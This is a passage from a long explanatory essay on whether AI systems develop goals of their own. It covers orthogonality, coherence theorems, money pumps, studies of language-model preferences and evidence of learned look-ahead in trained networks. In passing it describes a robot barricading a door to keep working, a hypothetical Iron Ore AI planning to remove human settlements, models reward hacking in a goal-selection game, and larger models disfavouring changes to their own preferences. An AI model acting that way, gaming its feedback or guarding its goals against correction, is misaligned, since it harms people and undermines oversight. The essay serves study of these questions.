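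Häggström calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out. Philosophers dispute all three parts. Müller and Cannon never state that they are moral realists, though Häggström thinks moral realism is implicit throughout their paper.

Häggström also has to assume that a machine can have a stable, narrow final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why a paperclip machine couldn't work out that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal, and switch. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He admits that this reply is a bit circular, because it relies on that assumption.

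The best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view is that people reflect on their goals and revise them. They note that this often happens when goals conflict, and such revision doesn't require moral truths. Someone who wants both money and time with her children can decide, based on other things she cares about, that she was wrong to care so much about money. A machine with several learned goals might do the same, but one with a single final goal would have nothing else to judge that goal by. This makes the single-goal machine Häggström's strongest case, though such machines may be unusual.

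The orthogonality thesis itself survives this dispute fairly well because it asserts only a possibility. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people defend this modest claim and then reason as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with picturing a machine's goal as a point that moves as the machine reflects. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if orthogonality holds, and it always ends up in the same place if the Tall Order holds. In between, it could have a moderate number of resting places, and builders would then need to start the machine near a good one.

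A machine that discovered the true morality still might not be safe. Müller and Cannon allow that it might conclude that human extinction is the best outcome. Häggström recalls a case in Bostrom's work in which pleasure is the only thing that matters. The machine would then have a moral reason to convert our brains into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

### Where could a new desire come from?

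Totschnig's machine acquires new goals by learning about values, but *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that learning alone can't produce them. The paper uses "desire" only to mean a disposition to take whatever actions the agent believes will bring something about. An agent can correct its beliefs by observing the world, as when someone who thinks it is raining looks out of the window. But looking out of the window won't make anyone *want* rain unless they already want something that rain would help with. So a new desire has to come from an existing desire or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.

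The paper calls a desire *productive* to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A hungry rabbit that notices some salad forms a desire to eat it, and its hunger will produce other desires in other situations. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, desires only to arrange pieces on a digital board into a winning position, from which it can derive a desire to move a particular pawn. If it had the broader desire to win chess matches, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it. On this account, a narrow desire can't produce a broader one, and a specialised system will remain specialised however skilled it becomes.

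That is a good reason not to expect AlphaZero to develop ambitions by practising chess, but people could still build a system that starts with a productive desire. The paper discusses such a machine, called Iron Ore AI, whose goal is to produce pig iron. As it gets more intelligent, it learns that there is ore under human settlements and plans to remove the settlements. The paper considers it unlikely that anyone would build this machine by mistake. But companies now sell agents that take instructions on a very wide range of subjects, and a disposition to do whatever the user asks is about as productive as a desire can be.

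If the argument is right, a machine can't get a new final goal from facts about value unless it already has some desire to do what is valuable. But the premise comes from Hume and is close to what Totschnig and the defenders of moral internalism deny, so the argument won't persuade them. An agent that could pick its own training data might also get around the argument, because it would have some control over the outside influence and might use that control to give itself new desires.

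### Whose purposes does a machine serve?

*AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026), by the philosopher Shea, summarises an argument that he makes at length in the journal *Mind & Language*. Shea holds that present AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, act for purposes, but that these purposes are imposed from outside. He thinks this is true even when the agents pursue goals that their developers never intended.

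By his criterion, an agent has purposes of its own if they arise "in synergy with" its goal-directed behaviour, as purposes do in nature. A bacterium is perhaps the simplest example, since swimming toward food keeps it alive and able to keep swimming. By contrast, when a robot moves boxes, the warehouse benefits. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* makes a similar distinction, and gives an organism's goal of keeping itself alive as an example of a goal that originates internally.

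Shea doesn't limit his criterion to living things. He thinks AI systems could develop towards meeting it and sees tiny hints of this already, but says people could also decide to keep them as increasingly powerful tools. Hossaini is more worried. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, he says organism-like agency could emerge in digital systems without high intelligence, and he considers this a nearer threat than superintelligence.

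One might object that evolution is also external to the organisms it shapes. No bacterium chose to seek food, and *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* describes natural selection as a kind of "programmer". *Biological agency* finds no support for the idea that organisms have goal-directed agency that physiology, development and natural selection can't explain. If those processes can make a bacterium's purposes its own, it isn't obvious why training couldn't do the same for a neural network.

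Shea could reply that natural selection has no purposes to impose, whereas developers do. This is a real difference, but the developers of the robot that fetches red things wanted it to fetch boxes, so it is hard to say whose purpose it serves when it fetches a red chair. The answer may matter for the ethical questions that Shea raises, such as the welfare of AI systems, but it doesn't change what the robot does.

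Researchers are still studying whether artificial systems could have agency. According to the University of Auckland's *Could AI develop goals of its own?* (2026), the John Templeton Foundation is funding a three-year, $7 million programme on this question and on how agency arises in living systems.

### Machines that pick goals by design

Some researchers already build machines that set goals for themselves, which they call *autotelic* agents. A typical one works in a loop:

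1. It generates possible goals, such as places to which it might push a ball.
2. It selects one, often by *learning progress*, meaning how fast it has been improving at that goal.
3. It practises, and rewards itself for getting closer to the goal it set.
4. It updates its skills and its record of progress, and starts again.

Suppose a robot arm is programmed to practise whichever task it is improving at fastest. Its success rate has recently risen from 94% to 95% at stacking blocks and from 20% to 40% at pushing a ball round a corner, and has stayed at 0% at catching flies, so it will practise with the ball. Nobody told it to choose that task, but it can't revise the rule it was given for choosing, so Totschnig would not count it as fully autonomous.

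Writing a program that finds goals which are both learnable and interesting is hard, so some researchers ask a language model to suggest them, assuming it has absorbed people's sense of what is interesting. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models' choices resemble people's. They compared 175 people with five models, each run 50 times, in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player picked one of six potions as a goal and guessed its recipe, an ordered series of two or four ingredients. The game then showed whether the guess was right. Some recipes contained other potions, so learning an easy one could help with a harder one.

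After a short practice with set goals, players had 144 turns in which they could pick any potion. They then took a surprise test on all six potions and on two new ones, whose recipes they could infer from the others. Players got no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes, so any effort to learn them came largely from their own interest.

| | Success during free choice | Surprise test, same six potions | Choice of easy potions | Repeating the last potion |
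|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 61% of turns | 54% of turns |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | higher | near perfect | similar | similar |
| GPT-5 | higher | lower | more often | more often |
| Qwen3 32B | higher | lower | more often | more often |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | lower | lower | more often | more often |
| Centaur | lower | lower | similar on average | less often |

People tended to learn the recipes one by one and then rehearse them in rotation. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B mostly found a recipe that worked and kept making it, which gave them high scores until the surprise test. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people, but its runs varied much less than people did. Even Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to imitate human behaviour, chose differently from people. Unlike people, several models also tended to pick whichever potion came first on the list.

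Molinaro and colleagues tested other explanations for the differences. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their success rates. It hardly changed GPT-5's choice of goals, but it led Gemini to rotate through the potions even more than people did. Neither telling the models to act as human participants nor replacing the potions with made-up words made much difference. The conclusion also held when a newer model, GPT-5.4, played the same on-screen version as the people.

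Molinaro and colleagues describe the repetition as a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a known solution to get positive feedback. A simpler explanation is that the model may have read the instructions as a request to brew potions successfully. It would then have good reason to keep brewing the one it knows, and it would be pursuing an assigned goal. Gemini worked through all six potions, which looks more like curiosity, but because somebody else wrote the menu, it is hard to tell whether Gemini was curious or read the instructions differently.

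## Do theorems about rational choice show that capable systems must have goals?

Omohundro's prediction that capable systems would make their choices more coherent came from economics, where theorems link consistent choices to the pursuit of a single measure of value. If those theorems covered every capable system, we could conclude that an AGI would weigh up outcomes as the box-moving robot does, without knowing anything about its training. The usual argument involves exploitation, which here means accepting a series of trades that is certain to end in a loss. Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales breaks the argument into three claims:

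1. AI will avoid exploitation.
2. Avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility.
3. We can predict what an agent that maximises expected utility will do.

*Utility* is the economists' word for the value an agent puts on an outcome, so expected utility is what the robot calculated when it chose between two doors. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) concludes that the argument fails, but that the way it fails helps us model advanced AI. All three claims have problems.

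### Paying to go round in circles

Suppose a robot prefers box A to box B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap any box for one it prefers. It has box C and 100 pennies when it meets a trader who owns the other two boxes.

| Trade | Box the robot now has | Pennies left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C | 100 |
| Swaps C for B | B | 99 |
| Swaps B for A | A | 98 |
| Swaps A for C | C | 97 |

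The robot has box C back and is three pennies poorer. After 33 rounds, it has paid 99 pennies and still has the same box.

Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* sets a demanding standard for such arguments. The victim must be otherwise rational, know in advance what decisions are coming, and still end up paying for something it could have kept for free. The trader above may not meet this standard, because it might refuse the first swap if it foresaw the whole round.

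Even a perfect money pump argument shows only that a system with inconsistent preferences would lose in some possible situation, which is weak support for the claim that AI will avoid exploitation. A capable system has reason to fix the inconsistencies that cause it losses, but it may never meet a trader who knows about the others, and looking for them takes time. It might also stop trading after a few small losses.

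### What the theorem proves

The best-known theorem comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models against the theorem's four axioms, sets them out formally. In plain words, they are:

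- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if it ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as getting B for certain.
- *Independence*: if it prefers one lottery to another, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of a third lottery into both.

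If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Continuity lets us find these numbers. If we give A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, and the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a 60% chance of A (with C otherwise), then B has a utility of 0.6. We can predict that the agent will prefer B to a coin toss between A and C, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

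People often violate independence. Many prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so no set of utilities fits both preferences. This is the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais.

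The theorem has the form "if the preferences satisfy the axioms, then these numbers exist", with no reference to traders or losses. The philosopher Elliott Thornley emphasises this in *There are no coherence theorems*. People who worry about AI often cite theorems as proof that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a strategy worse than another available to it. Thornley looked up the theorems and found none with that conclusion. An argument from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility needs a separate money pump for each axiom, and each money pump relies on its own assumptions.

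### A robot that only twitches

Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that even if all those money pumps work and an AGI does maximise expected utility, we still couldn't predict anything about its behaviour. Suppose a random number generator controls a robot's motors, so the robot only twitches. We can define a utility function over complete histories of the world that gives 1 to any history in which the robot makes exactly the movements it actually makes, and 0 to every other history. The twitching robot maximises this function perfectly. If it breaks down, we can choose a function that gives 1 to histories in which it breaks down at that moment.

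The same trick works for any behaviour. Even the robot that paid three pennies to get its own box back may have wanted exactly that series of swaps, much as a traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. So we can't tell whether an AGI will barricade a door just from knowing that it maximises some utility function.

Allowing only utility functions over results, such as the number of boxes in room A by evening, would rule out the twitching robot, but the theorem doesn't justify this restriction. Adding it assumes that the system cares about results, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove. The assumption may well be true of an AGI, because customers pay for results and developers train systems on tasks graded by results, but the theorem adds little to those reasons.

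### Coherence as a pressure

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that the theorem rules out no behaviour. But she argues that coherence can still make some behaviour more likely, because whether a system is coherent depends on what happens inside it as well as on what it does. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other can't agree on where to go, because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

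In her machine example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off in return for limiting gym use to the evenings. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and to have money, and it weighs these wants differently in different comparisons, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

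Grace describes three ways such a pressure could act. The system may correct itself, its makers or its training may correct it, or more coherent systems may outcompete it. She expects the system to end up with similar preferences that conflict less. A system that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to adopt an unrelated goal. It will also waste less effort. A company that rotates between three chief executives with different plans gets less done than it would under any one of them.

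No one knows how strong the pressure is. Grace points out that humans still aren't coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and that we still make the Allais choices. A system with nothing like preferences might not be under the pressure at all, although its makers could still want to change it.

A weaker argument still holds. If a system already has goals, and it or its trainers can detect waste, it will probably stop wasting resources in the situations it often meets. Its choices in those situations will look roughly like expected utility maximisation. This prediction is useful, but it assumes the system has goals, so it can't show that a capable system must have them.

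### Agents that leave some comparisons open

Completeness is probably the hardest axiom to defend with a money pump. An agent with incomplete preferences has some pairs of options where it neither prefers one nor counts them as equal. A small bonus distinguishes this from indifference. Someone exactly indifferent between careers in law and music would prefer law if it paid an extra dollar a year, but most people who can't decide between two careers still couldn't decide if one paid a dollar more.

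Suppose a robot has box A and a penny, and has no preference between the two together and box B. It swaps them for B. It also has no preference between B and box A without the penny, so it swaps again and ends up with what it started with, minus a penny. The robot could have avoided this loss by following a rule never to accept anything worse than an option it has already given up. Having given up A with a penny, it would refuse A alone and keep B. This sequence of swaps, called a money pump, works only if the agent has no such rule.

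A robot does less well if it swaps only for things it definitely prefers to what it has. It would also keep its penny in that case. But if it starts with only box A and is told that it can swap A for B and then B for A plus a penny, it will refuse the first swap because it doesn't prefer B to A, and so miss a free penny.

Gaps in a robot's preferences could be useful to the people around it. The robot built its barricade because it preferred moving a full day's boxes to moving half a day's. Suppose instead that it had preferences among full days and among half days, but none between a full day and a half day. Building the barricade would mean moving ten fewer boxes on a full day, and turning a half day into a full one wouldn't count as a gain. The robot would then have a reason to leave the door alone, and it would still move boxes as fast as it could.

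When the same options keep coming back, an agent with a memory and a sensible rule may look more and more like an agent with complete preferences, because each choice it makes limits the next. This doesn't help to predict its first choice, which is the one that matters if the agent is deciding whether to build a barricade.

### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Whether real systems satisfy the axioms is a separate question that researchers can test. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of statements from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each model which state of the world it preferred and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question with the options in both orders and counted how often the model picked each option.

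They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the predicted chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time.

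This function predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Cycles like the one in the money pump appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, compared with the 25% that would be expected from random choices. The value larger models placed on a lottery was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

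Nobody would have chosen to instil some of these rankings. GPT-4o's rankings implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This resembles Bostrom's point about protecting final goals, though Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that models actively resist change.

The method's weakness is that it forced the models to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they preferred both options equally or that it depended. When asked directly about their preferences, they gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, but some of that completeness seems to come from forcing a choice. The evidence for transitivity is stronger.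 In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to 1.000, although some models chose between nearly identical options based on their position.

A harder test is whether preferences carry over to new cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. If a model picks a statement over some alternative half the time, it should pick an improved version at least as often. On average, the rate at which models picked the statement rose without a dip in only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences, even though they correctly identified the better version in 97.3% of direct comparisons.

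One small dip is enough to fail a sequence, and the general trend was usually upward. Still, coherence did not increase steadily with size within the GPT-5.4 family:

| Model | Sequences without a dip, reasoning off | Sequences without a dip, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped more than size here, but it made another model, GLM-4.5, less consistent. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models to copy larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

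Models' numerical answers can also be inconsistent. If a person would pay $10 for a mug and $25 for a lamp, then $15 should make up for getting the mug instead of the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to make such judgments on a person's behalf and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. This is evidence about how well models track someone else's preferences, and only indirect evidence about the models' own.

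The inconsistencies may have a pattern. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, atomic half-lives, and people a runaway car might kill. In the last task, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. In nearly all cases, the inconsistencies were too large to be random noise around a single ranking.

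A mixture of several rankings often predicted the answers better. Suppose a model uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each. Each ranking is transitive, but overall the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Voters can produce the same cycle in an election. The number of rankings needed varied widely. For the runaway car, one was enough for Gemma 4 31B, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. Chawla and colleagues say only that models behave *as if* they had several rankings. A model that did have several would be more like Grace's couple arguing in the car than like a single planner.

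### When models fail, do they fail consistently?

Another group of researchers looked at mistakes instead of preferences. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) had suggested in a blog post that AI may go wrong by being a "hot mess", as people often are, and not by pursuing the wrong goal relentlessly. He and others tested the idea in *The Hot Mess of AI*. There, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

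error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Suppose a robot has to put boxes on a mark. If it always leaves them two metres to the left, its error is all bias. If it leaves half of them three metres to the left and half one metre to the right, the average is one metre to the left. The squared bias is 1 and the variance is 4, so variance makes up 80% of the error. Hägele and colleagues call this share *error-incoherence*.

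They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions but less consistently on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move toward it reliably.

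The main comparison does not separate reasoning length from difficulty, because models reason longest about hard questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave the conclusion open. Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and the longer ones were again less consistent, with similar accuracy. The difficulty of the question can't explain that result, but a model may reason for longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong. Telling models to reason for longer tests the effect of length more directly, and it slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of them. This fits the gains from reasoning in the GPT-5.4 family.

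In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects to the paper's measure of incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost totally incoherent, although it makes almost no errors, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM doesn't see why a high share of variance should reassure anyone that a model won't pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that we would be in a much better position with such a model, and that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

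The tasks also limit what the study could find. Nearly all had a clear right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had not rewarded the models for the wrong thing on these tasks. Such tasks are unlikely to reveal an unintended goal like that of the robot that fetches red things. Hägele and colleagues worry that when trainers specify the objective badly, consistent errors could become the main kind as models improve.

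*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* measure different things, so they can both be right even though they seem to contradict each other. Mazeika and colleagues averaged many one-letter answers about which outcome is better. Hägele and colleagues measured what share of the remaining error comes from differences between single attempts at a task. A chess player can say every time that they prefer winning to drawing, and still lose each game through a different blunder. As the player improves, the blunders become rarer but may stay just as varied.

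These preferences may also have little effect on the work models do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the forced-choice method on seven models and got rankings that predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked the same models to translate and to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports. If the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models compared the results without being told which outcome each was for, and picked the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, because when the prompt plainly told them to try hard, their work won 76.8% of comparisons.

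## Does pursuing a goal require forecasting its results?

A robot with coherent preferences about boxes still needs a way to turn them into actions. It can predict what each action would lead to and pick the one with the best result, as STRIPS did, or it can repeat whatever has worked before. Reinforcement learning researchers call the first method *model-based* and the second *model-free*. Dung's distinction between goal-directed and habitual control is nearly the same.

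### Habit and look-ahead

Suppose two robots carry boxes to a loading bay. If they turn left at a junction, they take a quick route through a hall, and the delivery is worth 8. If they turn right, they take a slower route around the outside of the building, and the delivery is worth 5. The model-based robot has stored which places connect to which. The model-free robot has stored only two numbers, 8 for left and 5 for right, which it learned from past deliveries.

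One night, builders brick up the doorway between the hall and the bay. Before work the next morning, someone wheels both robots past the new wall, and both see it. The model-based robot deletes "the hall leads to the bay", calculates that turning left is now worth 0, and turns right on its first trip. The model-free robot has no record connecting a left turn to that doorway, so its two numbers stay the same. It turns left and fails. Each failure moves the number for "left" a tenth of the way toward 0, from 8 to 7.2, then 6.5, 5.8, 5.2 and 4.7. The robot turns right only after five failed trips.

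Acting from habit is quick because the agent only has to look up a number, and it works well as long as the surroundings stay the same. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could arise in machines that simply sense and react. Model-free systems have since learned a wide range of tasks. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that such a system can't become a general agent without learning how its world works.

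### What a capable agent's choices reveal

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states. In each state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. These probabilities never change. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Here, a world model means an estimate of the probabilities. (Other researchers use the term for many kinds of system, including video generators and learned simulators. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment.)

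A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is reasonably competent at every goal up to that depth:

chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × best chance that any agent could have.

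A regret bound limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible chance of success, and δ is the largest shortfall allowed, as a fraction of that chance. If the best possible chance is 80% and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The proof recovers the probabilities from which half of an either-or goal the agent pursues. Suppose a robot gets a box through a narrow door on 70% of its pushes, and an experimenter wants to learn this figure from the robot's choices. She tells it to make ten pushes and offers it two goals, to succeed at most *r* times or more than *r* times. Its first move has to show which goal it has picked, and every push has to be the same, so it can't fail on purpose.

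| *r* | Chance of at most *r* successes | Chance of more than *r* successes | Better goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most 8 |

An ideal robot switches goals when *r* reaches 7. From that switch alone, the experimenter can infer that the success rate is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at 70, which narrows the range to between 0.694 and 0.704. A less competent robot's switch gives a less precise estimate. For example, if δ is 0.5, the robot may pick either goal when *r* is 6 or 7.

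For a true probability *P*, the theorem guarantees that the error in the recovered estimate is no more than

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the narrow door and a δ of 0.1, the permitted error is 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Longer goals can make up for unreliability. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance at depth 1,001 still reveals the probability to within 0.07. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If a push breaks the door once in a thousand times, the permitted error at depth 101 is almost five times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent by this standard with almost no information about rare accidents.

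The result doesn't hold for an agent whose goals all concern the next step. To get a box through on a single push, a robot only has to know which door is more likely to work. It picks the wide door whether the chances are 0.95 and 0.7 or 0.3 and 0.2. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that makes perfect one-step choices whatever the probability of a given result, so nobody could learn that probability from its choices. This fits the amoeba, which follows its source without predicting anything.

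The theorem by Richens and colleagues starts from success at goals, which people can measure. It therefore avoids a weakness of the arguments from coherence, which can be used to assign beliefs and preferences even to a robot that twitches at random. Their experiments suggest that the result is also fairly robust. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities still became more accurate as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

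But the theorem shows only that an agent's choices *contain* the information needed for forecasts. A giant lookup table, like the one for noughts and crosses, would contain it too if it covered every goal and every history. The original proof assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions and extends the result to less general agents. The theorem also doesn't cover the bricked-up doorway, which changes the rules of the environment. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model.

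### Evidence from inside trained networks

Experiments can test whether a trained network uses such information to look ahead. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, normally combines its network with a hand-written search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. On its own, the network picks a move after a single pass over the position. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, a pawn takes it, and White's rook then gives checkmate.

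Jenner and colleagues ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece added. Then they copied the internal numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If the network's choice got worse, the numbers for that square had mattered. Copying the numbers for the square where the rook would land two turns later lowered the odds of the right first move enough, on average, to turn a 50% probability into 13%. Apart from the first move's own square and the altered one, the most important other square would have lowered it only to about 37%. They also trained a *probe*, a small program that reads information out of a network's internal numbers, which identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

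In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that a chess-playing neural network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that how it looks ahead varies greatly from one position to another.

A network can also find the right move and then not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would have picked at each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the solution appeared at a middle layer but was replaced in the final answer, usually by a quieter move. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead was working normally, but the last layers favoured safe play. When they steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Evidently, a network can look ahead and still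 have habits that sometimes override the result.

Unlike Leela, which is trained to match the results of a hand-written search, the agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) had no search to imitate. It learned by model-free methods to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues trained probes to read from the network, for each square of the grid, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these readings traced routes from the boxes to the marked squares. The routes seemed to grow both forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. The routes became more accurate when the researchers held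 the agent still for five steps.

To test whether the agent relied on these routes, the researchers built 200 levels where it could walk a short or a long path, and another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long path. They then changed the network's internal numbers to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. Depending on which of three layers they changed, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of trials and pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random changes of a similar size worked in about a third of trials at most. The routes also adjusted in examples where walls appeared or vanished, as the model-based robot's route did at the junction. "Model-free" therefore describes only how people trained the agent, not what the network learned.

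Language models show something similar on a small scale. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, although it writes one token at a time, starts looking for a rhyme before it gets to the end of a line. In an example from Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the first line ended in "grab it", and "rabbit" was already active inside the model at the line break, before it had written the second line. When the researchers suppressed the planned word at the line break and inserted another, the model wrote a line that led to the new word. The same change at other points had no effect.

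Not all other models work this way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of open models, more clearly in larger ones, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. *What's the Plan?* reports that steering can change the coming rhyme in many models. Both results could be right, because a model might respond to an inserted rhyme even if it doesn't normally store and use one of its own.

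Moving through a space is closer to what STRIPS did than planning a rhyme, which is a plan for the model's own words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, could move to a goal one step at a time using text maps of grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. A probe applied before the model began to reason labelled roughly 70% to 75% of the squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it was poor at finding walls. STRIPS, by comparison, had an exact list of where everything was.

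When the model made a wrong move, the move would have been right on the decoded map 58% of the time. Many of its mistakes may therefore come from a blurred picture of the grid and not from a lack of direction. A second probe tried to read the next ten moves all at once:

- *After the model had reasoned*, the probe got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 42% before reasoning and 25% for a guess.
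- *Before the model had reasoned*, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Guesswork would manage that about once in a thousand attempts.

The model shows some trace of a plan, but the trace fades quickly after the first move. The model was still good at sub-goals. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. It also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs without a door, perhaps because keys usually matter in games. Arghal and colleagues then tried to change the model's moves by copying in numbers from an altered grid. This worked only when they changed every layer at once and at certain positions in the text, so it is unclear whether the decoded map and plan guide the model.

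### How long a task can an agent finish?

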